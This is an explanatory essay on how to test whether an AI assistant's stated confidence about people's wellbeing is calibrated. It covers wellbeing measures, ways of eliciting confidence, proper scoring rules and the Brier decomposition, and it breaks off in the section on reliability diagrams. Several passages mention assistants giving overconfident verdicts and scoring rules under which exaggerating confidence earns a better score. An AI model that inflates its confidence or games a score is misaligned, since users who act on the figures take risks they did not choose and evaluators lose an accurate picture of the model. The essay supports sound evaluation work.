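# Testing whether an AI's confidence about people's wellbeing is calibrated

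## What calibration means for judgments about wellbeing

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The same definition applies to an AI system that attaches probabilities to its claims. It is harder to apply when the claims are about wellbeing, meaning how well someone's life is going for them, because no instrument measures wellbeing the way a rain gauge measures rainfall.

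Suppose an AI assistant advises thousands of people on whether to change jobs. Each user describes their current work, the offer, and their life outside work. The assistant recommends for or against the move and says how confident it is, for example 80%, that the person will be better off in the new job. A year later, someone checks how the users are doing. If the assistant is calibrated, about 80% of the people who were told "80%" will be better off.

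Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes users asking Claude, the company's AI assistant, whether to take a job or move halfway across the world. The company wants to train Claude not to give overconfident verdicts, such as agreeing that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call." But a developer needs something to compare the confidence with to tell that a verdict is overconfident, and Anthropic acknowledges that how to measure good guidance is still an open question. Chat transcripts end before the user starts the new job, so they don't show how the decision turned out. The company suggests interviewing people some time after they received the guidance, and a calibration test would need roughly that kind of follow-up.

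Developers have a second reason to care about calibration. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, instructs Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. A model that does this is in effect forecasting how people's lives will go, whether or not it gives a number. OpenAI (2025), the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes, but this only helps if the expressed uncertainty is about right. An assistant that gives a 60% chance when 90% was justified also does harm, because it discourages people from choices that would have been good for them.

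The assistant's stated confidence affects what it is sensible for the user to do next. At 95% she might hand in her notice and sell her flat, while at 60% she might ask for six months of unpaid leave and rent somewhere first. If the assistant is right only about 60% of the time when it says "95%", a user who acts on that figure takes a gamble she would have turned down had she known.

### A property of many claims

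Suppose a hospital pharmacist has a job offer from a drug company in another city, and the assistant tells her it is 70% confident that she will be better off there. She takes the job and is miserable. The 70% may still have been reasonable, since it left a 30% chance that she would not be better off. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of research on the subject, explains that one false statement does not discredit a probability of 0.7, but if a judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 of them are true, something is wrong with the judge.

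Independence between cases matters. If a thousand users joined the same company and it went bankrupt, the assistant would have a thousand misses, but they would be hardly more evidence against its calibration than one miss.

To test calibration, an evaluator collects many of the assistant's claims, groups them by stated confidence, and calculates the share of each group that came true. The assistant is overconfident at the 80% level if fewer than 80% of those claims came true, and underconfident if more did. Overconfidence is the more common error in people and is frequent in language models. The same assistant can be overconfident in the 90s and underconfident in the 60s, so an average over all its claims may hide both errors.

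Calibration can be tested without knowing whether 70% was the true probability for the pharmacist. The test compares the stated probabilities with what happened across a group of people who may have nothing in common except the number they heard. The statistician Dawid argues in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster doesn't need a true probability. Defining the true chance of rain on a particular day would require picking out other days that were identical in all relevant respects, and he doubts that different forecasters would agree on which days those are. Finding people equivalent to the pharmacist would be even harder.

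The choice of people matters, though, because a forecaster is calibrated with respect to a population, as Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) stress in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. The job-change assistant might be calibrated over all its users even if its forecasts are much too optimistic for people over 55 and too pessimistic for recent graduates. The overall result would then be of little help to a 58-year-old user. Testers can also require calibration within each group, a stricter condition that Cruz and colleagues note is often used by researchers to define fairness.

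### Accuracy and resolution

A calibrated assistant can still be useless. Suppose 1,000 users take the new job and 600 of them end up better off, so the base rate (the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs) is 60%. An assistant that tells every one of them "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but it tells the pharmacist nothing about her own case. Dawid gives a similar example of a weather forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day.

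A more discerning assistant might tell 500 of these people "90%" and the other 500 "30%". If 450 people in the first group and 150 in the second turn out better off, this assistant is calibrated too, but it has also separated the people more likely to end up better off from those less likely to. This ability is called resolution, and it makes the advice useful.

Accuracy is a separate measure, the share of yes-or-no calls that turn out right. A brash assistant might sort the same 1,000 people into the same two groups as the discerning one but tell them "99%" and "1%". If anything above 50% counts as a yes, both assistants make identical calls and are right about 800 people, but only the discerning one is calibrated. A user who hears "99%" from the brash assistant has no way of knowing that one person in ten in her group ends up no better off. Statisticians have scoring formulas that reward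 both calibration and resolution.

A good assistant will probably often express only modest confidence about people's wellbeing. A quiz question has one right answer, so someone who knows the subject can be nearly certain every time. Cruz and colleagues point out that outcomes for people are different, since some job applicants who look the same on paper will do well and others won't. Given only what users type into a chat window, even the best possible assistant might often have to say "65%".

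### Three judgments about one person

The phrase "better off" has been doing two jobs so far, and a test has to pull them apart.

The simplest thing an assistant can judge is how well someone is doing now. It might conclude from the pharmacist's messages that she is worn out and unhappy at the hospital, and she can confirm or deny that today.

An outcome claim is about how a person will fare under the option she actually takes, such as "If you accept, you will be more satisfied with your life in a year than you are now." Testers can check this claim after a year.

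A comparison claim is about which option is better for her, such as "You will be more satisfied in a year if you accept than if you stay." Advice depends on this claim, but nobody can observe both halves of it. If the pharmacist rates her life 5 out of 10 today, takes the job, and rates it 6 a year later, the outcome claim was right. But perhaps her difficult manager at the hospital was about to retire, and she would have rated her life 7 if she had stayed. In that case the comparison claim was wrong, and no survey will record the 7. Conversely, someone whose rating drops from 5 to 4 after a move may still have chosen well, if the old employer was about to cut half the staff.

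An assistant could do very well on outcome claims and badly on comparison claims. This could easily happen if people tend to ask for career advice at a low point. Many of them would recover within the year whatever they decided, so an assistant that told everyone to leave their jobs would often appear to have been right.

### What "better off" could mean

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division into three families of theory. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Critics question whether a person would be well off plugged into a machine that fed her only pleasant illusions. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants or, in more refined versions, what she would want if fully informed.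 They have to decide whether counting blades of grass would be best for a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants to do that most. Objective-list theorists hold that wellbeing includes more than pleasure and satisfied desire, and that things such as friendship and knowledge are also good for people. Critics often call this view elitist because it seems to credit people with goods they neither enjoy nor want.

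Anyone running a calibration test has to pick a wellbeing standard, a view of what is good for a person, to judge whether the AI's claims are correct. In practice this usually means choosing which questions to ask people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises national statistics offices, recommends wordings in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025). The main one is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered from 0 to 10. Others cover job satisfaction, how worthwhile one's activities feel, and how happy, worried, calm or sad one felt yesterday.

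*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes two further methods, which measure feelings closer to when they happen. Researchers can prompt people at random moments of the day to record their mood, or have them reconstruct the previous day and report how they felt during each activity. Researchers can also ask for the person's later verdict. In the job case, the obvious question is whether the pharmacist is glad, a year on, that she moved.

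None of these measures exactly matches a theory of wellbeing. Reports of feeling come closest to what hedonists care about. A life satisfaction answer is the person's own overall judgment, and is arguably better evidence of whether her life is going the way she wants. To satisfy an objective-list theorist, the tester would have to look directly at things like the person's friendships, health and knowledge, regardless of how she feels about them.

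Judgments about wellbeing also depend on whether they cover a moment or a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even if the total wellbeing is the same. On that view, two bad years at the start of a good career may detract less from a life than two equally bad years at the end, but a survey at month twelve would miss the later improvement.

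### Noisy, delayed and contested labels

Whatever standard the tester picks, each claim needs a welfare label, the recorded answer used to judge whether the claim was right. A rain forecaster gets her label by checking a rain gauge the next morning. Welfare labels are worse than rain labels, for reasons that need different remedies.

Self-reports of wellbeing are noisy. A pharmacist who answers a follow-up survey on an evening when her train home was cancelled might put down a 5, when on Saturday she would have put a 7, even though nothing else in her life has changed. Kapteyn and colleagues observe that people probably construct such an answer only when someone asks, and may rely on their current mood and whatever they happen to remember, though researchers disagree about how large the effect is. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) warns that the questions just before can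 also affect the answer, as can the choice between a phone call and a web form. Asking her husband instead would not solve the problem, because the OECD advises against letting anyone answer on another person's behalf.

The outcomes also arrive late. The pharmacist spends her first months in the new job learning the software and everyone's names. Whether the move was good for her may depend on whether she is promoted in her fourth year, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the assistant that advised her. A survey at six weeks gives a result much sooner, but it only measures how those six weeks went.

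Some labels are contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the choice of a highly paid job many miles from one's friends and family, which is close to the pharmacist's situation. Suppose that ten years later everyone knows how it went. She is richer and proud of her work, but she sees her old friends only twice a year and is lonely most weekends. She says she would do it again. Her brother thinks she is better off and her oldest friend thinks she isn't, though they agree on every fact. A desire theorist might side with the brother, while a hedonist might side with the friend because of the lonely weekends.

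Asking the pharmacist again on a better day would help with the cancelled train, and waiting would help with the promotion. Neither would settle the argument between her brother and her friend, because they are not missing any information. A tester who averages away their disagreement as survey error takes a position on what is good for her without saying so. It is more honest to state which standard the test uses, or to run it under several and report each result. For example, of the claims the assistant made at 80% confidence, 80% might be right by life satisfaction but only 60% by daily mood.

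## Wording the claim and recording the confidence

An assistant might well tell the pharmacist "this job would be good for you", but nobody could mark that sentence right or wrong. Someone has to rewrite it before it can be tested, so that two strangers who knew how her year had gone would agree on whether it came true. The tester then needs a probability from the assistant, and the several ways of getting one can give different numbers for the same claim.

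### Making the claim checkable

The tester first specifies the person and the option. "Taking the job" could mean signing the contract, turning up on the first day, or staying for six months. If the tester chooses the first day, the claim becomes "If she starts work at the drug company by 1 March, it will be good for her." If she turns the offer down, the tester sets the claim aside as neither right nor wrong. The test therefore covers only people who moved, and they may differ from those who stayed. The claim also doesn't compare the new job with staying at the hospital, so it can't show that moving was the better choice.

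The claim that the job will be "good for her" needs a measure of wellbeing. With the OECD's life satisfaction question, the claim becomes "If she starts work at the drug company by 1 March, her life satisfaction will go up." This wording leaves out anything her rating doesn't reflect, which might include lonely weekends.

The tester also needs a threshold, because "go up" leaves unclear how to score people who give the same whole number twice, as they often do. Suppose that of 1,000 people who move, 450 give a higher number a year later, 300 give the same number and 250 give a lower one. The claim "higher than before" is then true for 45% of them, and "at least as high as before" is true for 75%. An assistant that told all of them "60%" would be overconfident on the first wording and underconfident on the second. Any threshold also discards the size of the change, since a rise from 5 to 6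 counts the same as a rise from 5 to 9. A tester who worries about large falls can add a second claim with its own probability, for example that the person's rating will fall by three points or more.

The date is a compromise. Twelve months after her first day is late enough for the novelty to have worn off, and it is about the same time of year as her earlier answer. But it is too early to capture the effect of a promotion she might get in her fourth year.

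Someone has to decide whether the claim was right. If it predicts a rating from 0 to 10, the pharmacist decides this herself by giving her rating. If she writes a paragraph about how the year went, another person or a model has to read it and decide, preferably without knowing how confident the assistant was. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) hid the confidence figures in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, where the claims were much easier to check. They had one language model check 100 biographical claims by another against Wikipedia. It marked 20 as contradicted, but when the researchers checked those 20 themselves, they overturned 15 of the labels. They point out that a correct answer given with high confidence looks exactly like overconfidence if its label is wrong.

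Finally, she may not reply. Suppose the AI told 1,000 people they had an 80% chance of being better off, 700 of them answered the survey, and 560 of those, exactly 80%, were better off. If none of the 300 who didn't answer were better off, the true share is 56%, and if all of them were, it is 86%. Leaving them out assumes that they resemble the people who replied, but someone who has just quit the new job may not want to answer a survey about it. The tester should write down the rule for non-replies in advance.

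The finished claim might read:

> If the pharmacist starts work at the drug company by 1 March 2027, twelve months after her first day she will give a higher answer to the OECD life satisfaction question than the 5 she gave on 10 January. Her own reply settles the claim. If she has not replied after two reminders and 30 days, the claim counts as unanswered, and the results will show the range of possible outcomes for unanswered claims.

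It is ugly, but two strangers could settle it. The same template works for other decisions and other measures.

### Her answer or her wellbeing

She wanted to know how her life would go, but the finished claim is about a number she will put on a form. An assistant could therefore be right about her life and still look badly calibrated.

Suppose the assistant has good grounds for thinking there is a 95% chance that her life will have improved in a year. Suppose also that 85% of people whose lives have improved give a higher number on the survey, and that 20% of the others do too, because they happen to answer on a good day. The chance that she gives a higher number is then

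0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.8175,

or about 82%. If the assistant takes the question to be about her life and answers "95%", it will look overconfident by 13 points when the tester scores it against the forms. If it takes the question to be about the form and answers "82%", it will look calibrated. The two answers reflect the same view of her prospects.

Predicting her report is easier to test than predicting her underlying wellbeing, because the reply settles the prediction and the tester doesn't need to estimate how noisy replies are. But an assistant can do well by predicting things that affect answers and not wellbeing, such as whether the follow-up will come by phone or web form. Predicting her underlying wellbeing is closer to what she asked for, but no single reply settles that claim, and the tester must estimate the noise in replies before scoring anything. The amount of noise also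 depends on the wellbeing standard.

A tester can ask for both probabilities in separate questions and score the first directly. If the assistant gives the same figure for both, its answers probably don't account for the noise.

### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to record a model's confidence is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100, which researchers call verbal or verbalized confidence. Any model that can chat can respond, even if its developer gives no access to its inner workings. Asking adds a few words to the prompt, or takes one extra call if the request comes after the answer.

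Models use very little of the 0–100 scale, though. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "100" on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. On a scale from 0 to 20, every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones somewhat better than on the 0–100 scale. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't help, because the models' answers stayed near the top. A habit of answering "90" or "95" would do more harm with wellbeing claims, where the justified confidence may often be around 65%, than in a quiz that the model mostly gets right.

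The tester can also read token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. If the prompt presents a claim and allows only "True" or "False" in reply, the tester can look up how much probability the model put on "True". This needs only one call and one word of output, but the company running the model has to make the probabilities available. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, could not get them for two of the study's four reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning before they answer).

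Raw token probabilities are often too extreme. Kumaran corrected them by temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a constant T and converts the results back into probabilities that add up to one. The models that answered without reasoning needed a T between 3.4 and 7.8. With two possible answers and T = 5, a raw 99.9% becomes 80%. The tester has to choose T using a separate set of questions with known answers, and for wellbeing claims those answers would take a year to collect.

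The term "token probability" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model puts 30% on "True", 10% on "False" and the other 60% on words such as "Based" that would begin a longer reply. Its confidence is 30% if the tester uses the raw figure and 75% if only the two permitted answers count. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared these two definitions on five small open models. Switching definitions changed the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 15 percentage points, and in the worst case the gap went from 89 points to 7.

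A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. This needs no special access, but every repeat requires another call. With three repeats, the confidence can take only four values. The model can also make the same mistake each time. Meyer and colleagues put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then asked each question three more times. All three repeats matched the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

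Agreement has a worse problem with forecasts. An assistant that puts the pharmacist's chances at 65% should answer "yes, she will be more satisfied" every time, because that answer is more likely to be right. The tester would then record 100% agreement for a 65% forecast. Token probabilities can overstate confidence in the same way if the assistant reasons first, because it has already settled on "yes" before it states its answer. It makes more sense to ask for a probability several times and average the replies.

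The fourth method is to interpret the words the assistant already uses. It requires only the transcripts, so it works on old conversations, and it tests what users read. The difficulty is turning words into numbers. A table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several earlier studies of how people interpret these phrases, and puts "very likely" at 85%, "quite likely" at 72% and "somewhat likely" at 59%. Some words are harder to convert. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a synthesis of 20 studies found broad agreement on most expressions but not on "possible".

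*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was more common. When researchers held frequency constant, people also took phrases to mean a higher probability when the event was more severe. "There's some chance of it" may therefore suggest a higher figure to the pharmacist when it refers to losing her job than when it refers to a longer commute. Using a language model to convert phrases into probabilities is cheaper than paying a panel of readers, but earlier work described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that a model's own beliefs about a statement distort its reading of the probability word much more than people's beliefs do. A model that thinks moving for work is usually a mistake might assign too low a figure when another model says such a move will "probably" turn out well.

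*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hedged statement by the spread of probabilities that different readers take from it, instead of giving each phrase a single number. It models the spread with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average reading is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means readers agree more closely. With α = 14 and β = 6, the average is 70% and most readers fall between 60% and 80%. With α = 1.4 and β = 0.6, the average is still 70%, but the readings cover nearly the whole scale. If claims worded the second way come true 70% of the time, the assistant is calibrated to the average reading but still misleads the many readers who take the wording to mean a much higher or lower probability.

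### What the stated number tracks

People naturally read an assistant's figure of 80% as its estimate of the chance that it is right. Kumaran tested that reading with a design based on experiments in which rodents and primates make a choice and then decide whether to stick with it.

In the first stage, a model answered a question. In a separate call, it then rated how likely its answer was to be correct, using ten labelled steps from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Models that did not reason first were also tested with a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts did not hint at the second stage, in which the model saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or abstain, in which case the user would get "I don't know". Kumaran could then check whether the confidence rating better predicted the answer's correctness or the model's later decision.

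Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered multiple-choice questions on general facts and on science and mathematics without reasoning first. Kumaran also tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on, and added two harder sets of questions for them.

The study measures success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives confidences of 90, 80 and 60 to three right answers, and 70 and 50 to two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random confidences would score about 0.5, and a perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones would score 1. AUROC doesn't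 measure calibration, so the score would stay the same if the model halved all its confidences.

For the models that did not reason first, verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 on the labelled steps and from 0.51 to 0.68 on the numerical scale, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Verbal confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would later commit to its answer. On the general facts questions, GPT-4o's numerical confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for commitment and 0.61 for correctness. Averaged over all the models, question sets and prompts, the AUROC of verbal confidence was 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness, while token probabilities had no such gap.

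Part of this gap could arise even if confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of being right. If a model commits whenever its confidence is high enough, its confidence will predict the decision better than it predicts the truth. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models that did not reason first, the remainder on the labelled scale still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence is closer to a readiness to commit to an answer than to an estimate of its truth. This argument depends on token probabilities being a good proxy for the model's evidence. That is less plausible for reasoning models, where verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons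 Kumaran could make. However, verbal confidence in the reasoning models also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

Meyer and colleagues got much better results from stated numbers, with AUROCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, against 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement between repeats. Their models were right more than 90% of the time, so each figure is based on eight or nine errors. Their questions were also open-ended, while Kumaran's models had to choose among options that included plausible wrong answers. The usefulness of a stated number probably depends a good deal on the model and the task. Neither study included forecasts about people.

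Kumaran's second stage would be easy to add to a wellbeing test. After the assistant gives its probability for the pharmacist, the tester asks it whether to send her the advice or withhold it. A year later, the tester can check whether the probabilities predicted how people fared or only which advice the assistant was willing to send.

### Sensitivity to wording

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much stated confidence changes when only the instructions around a question change. They tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions. Rewording the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", hardly changed stated confidence, with a typical spread of about 1 percentage point among replies that gave the same answer. Rewording the request for confidence produced a spread of about 9 points.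 These rewordings used different scales, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or had the model pick from a list of phrases. Cruz and colleagues' census study also found that the answer format matters.

Some individual cases are much more extreme than these averages. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a large Mistral model gave the same answer under all ten versions of the instruction, but its stated confidence was 100% under five and 0% under the other five.

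Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two other ways. One was to ask for the chance that the answer was wrong and subtract it from 100%. These changes moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. If the assistant recommended a move only when its confidence was above 80%, a similar share of users might get different advice because of the wording of a question they never saw.

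Steady confidence can be a problem when answers differ in meaning. Xia and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence barely changed between such answers, so a model may give 90% to each of two conflicting answers. To check for this with a wellbeing claim, the tester can ask in one conversation for the chance that her rating will be higher, and in a fresh one for the chance that it will be the same or lower. The two figures should add up to 100%.

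Rewording a claim about wellbeing carries the extra risk of changing the claim. Checking whether someone is "happier in a year" takes a different survey question from checking whether she is "more satisfied with her life in a year," though a prompt writer might treat the two phrases as interchangeable.

### A short protocol

1. Fix the wording. Try several versions on practice claims, choose one for the claim and one for the confidence request, and use them unchanged for every user. Put a random sample of cases through a second version as well, and report how far the numbers move.

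2. Allow a full range of probabilities. The assistant should be able to answer anywhere from 0% to 100%, in steps of five points or finer. Look at the practice replies before the main run. If nearly all of them are 90 or 95, the test will reveal very little about the assistant's calibration at 60%, however many people take part.

3. Record refusals and unreadable replies, separately for each wording. On one task, Karmakar and Chatterjee got a readable confidence from a small Mistral model in only one reply out of 500 under one version of the prompt, though other versions worked much better. An assistant might also decline to give a number for people in the most difficult situations. If the tester drops those cases without counting them, the assistant will seem to have faced an easier set of users than it did.

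4. Store the answers before anyone knows the outcomes. Keep the date, the model version, the exact prompt and the whole reply, together with the rules for settling the claim. Whole replies allow later repairs. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering, a scoring program that read only the first character of each reply cut their apparent accuracy by 72% to 88%, and rereading the same saved replies recovered most of the loss. The tester can also publish a hash of the file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the contents, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody adjusted a probability or a threshold after the surveys came back.

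## Scoring stated confidence against outcomes

When the follow-up surveys come back, the tester pairs the probability the assistant gave for each claim with a 1 if the claim came true or a 0 if it did not. A scoring rule turns each pair into a number, and the average of these numbers is the assistant's score. The choice of rule matters because some reasonable-looking rules give better scores to assistants that exaggerate their confidence.

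### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Suppose the assistant told the pharmacist there was an 80% chance that she would give a higher answer in a year. If she does, the assistant scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if she doesn't, it scores 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better. An assistant that always gives a 50% chance scores 0.25 whatever happens.

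The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the assistant gave to what happened. The 80% forecast therefore scores −ln(0.8) = 0.22 if the claim came true and −ln(0.2) = 1.61 if it didn't. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, trace the score's use in weather forecasting to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1952 that the UK Met Office's funding should vary with its score.

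The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. A false claim made at 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98, which rises only to 0.998 at 99.9%. The logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. One such miss makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. A model that answers "100" as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's tests would soon have an infinite average. Testers can avoid this by treating "100%" as 99%, but then the result depends on the cap they chose.

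### Why honest reporting gets the best score

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory. The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes only a few lines.

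Suppose the assistant believes that a claim has probability q but reports p. With probability q the claim comes true and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on what the assistant reports. The term (p − q)² is zero if the assistant reports its belief and positive otherwise. An assistant that believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it says "70%" and 0.25 if it says "90%".

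The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which has its only minimum at p = q. But it can penalise misreports of the same size very differently. Under the Brier score, inflating a belief of 90% to 99% raises the expected penalty by as much as inflating one of 60% to 69%, because both reports are 9 points off. Under the logarithmic score, the first misreport raises it about eight times as much as the second.

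Gneiting and Raftery connect this difference to the decisions people make with a forecast. One user might take a new job if the chance of being better off is above 50%, while another, who would have to sell her flat, wants 95%. We can write both scores as an average of the losses that users with different thresholds would suffer by relying on the stated probability. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score weights a threshold c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about five times as large at 95% as at 50%. A tester who worries mainly about users taking drastic steps on very confident advice therefore has reason to report the logarithmic score as well.

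The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to forecasts of the pharmacist's rating from 0 to 10, so the tester doesn't have to reduce her answer to yes or no. It adds up the Brier scores for the claims "0 or lower", "1 or lower" and so on along the scale. Suppose the assistant gives 20% to a rating of 5, 50% to a 6 and 30% to a 7. If the pharmacist answers 6, the total is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. If she answers 7, it is 0.53, and if she answers 9, it is 2.53. Higher totals are worse, so the rule penalizes larger misses more. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is proper.

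### A rule that rewards exaggeration

Squaring the gap may look like a needless complication. A simpler rule would score the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, so that an 80% forecast scores 0.2 if the claim comes true and 0.8 if it doesn't. With belief q and report p, the expected score is now

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p + q − 2pq.

For a belief of 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling as the stated probability p rises. Honestly reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.42, while reporting 90% gives 0.34 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, point out that under this linear score a forecaster should report 100% whenever its belief is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. At exactly one half, every report has the same expected score.

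An improper scoring rule, such as the linear score, is a problem even if the assistant does not adjust its stated confidence to raise its score. Bröcker and Smith argue that improper rules are internally inconsistent because they can rank a wrong forecast above the probabilities that generated the outcomes. A developer who used the linear score to choose between two versions of an assistant would tend to release the one that exaggerates its confidence.

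The way a tester applies a proper rule can also make it improper. Suppose the assistant has to pick a range, either "50–90%" or "90–100%", and the tester calculates the Brier score from the midpoints, 70% and 95%. An assistant that believes 85% can expect a better score from picking "90–100%", even though 85% falls in the other range, because 85% is closer to 95% than to 70%. Mitchell and Ferro prove that scoring by midpoints is proper only if all the ranges have the same width.

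### A worked example

Suppose an assistant makes one claim about each of 200 people. It states 90% confidence in 100 of the claims, and 80 of those come true. It states 60% confidence in the other 100, and 60 of those come true.

In the first group, the 80 true claims score 0.01 each and the 20 false ones score 0.81 each, for a total of 17. In the second group, the 60 true claims score 0.16 each and the 40 false ones score 0.36 each, for a total of 24. The Brier score is the average over all 200 claims, 41/200 = 0.205.

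That number mixes several things together. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. The Brier score equals

miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of claims made at that confidence that came true. The first group is off by 0.1 and the second by 0, so miscalibration is ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0 = 0.005.

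Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall base rate. The base rate is 140/200, or 70%, and the groups' shares were 80% and 60%, so resolution is 0.1² = 0.010. The formula subtracts resolution because higher resolution means a better score.

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. It depends only on the outcomes, so no assistant can change it. The three terms give 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205, which matches the Brier score.

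Siegert's derivation also shows what the terms mean in practice. If the tester replaces every "90%" with 80%, the share that came true, the Brier score falls from 0.205 to 0.200. That drop of 0.005 is the miscalibration. An assistant that says "70%" about everyone scores 0.210, and the difference of 0.010 between that and the corrected score of 0.200 is the resolution.

| Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
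|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
| 80% or 60% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| 70% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The assistant that always says "70%" is perfectly calibrated but scores worse than the overconfident one, because its lack of resolution worsens its score more than overconfidence worsens the other assistant's.

The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores across different sets of claims. Suppose 5% of people report a fall of three points or more after a move. An assistant that says "5%" to everyone scores 0.0475 on that claim, which looks far better than 0.205 but requires no knowledge of any individual. Low uncertainty can also hide very poor calibration. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of language models in several languages, describes a Llama 3 model that had its worst calibration error in Chinese but nearly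 its best Brier score outside English. Most of its Chinese answers were wrong, and its confidence was uniformly low but still far too high given how few it got right.

Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing forecasters directly only if they faced exactly the same cases. If the tester drops refusals, the assistants may end up being scored on different cases. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used a four-option quiz, scored each refusal as a random answer given at 25% confidence. For wellbeing claims, the tester could score a refusal as if the assistant had stated the base rate.

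But the base rate may be too easy a benchmark. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures made one to three months ahead. Their resolution was 0.079 when he compared them with the long-run record, but only 0.043 when he compared them with a simple forecast based on the previous summer. People who rate their lives 2 out of 10 have more room to rise than people who rate them 9, so the pharmacist's starting answer alone may predict a good deal. A tester should check whether the assistant does better than a forecast based only on that answer.

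### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of claims that came true on the vertical axis. A calibrated assistant's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In the worked example, the point for the 60% claims is on the diagonal, while the point for the 90% claims is below it because only 80% of them came true.

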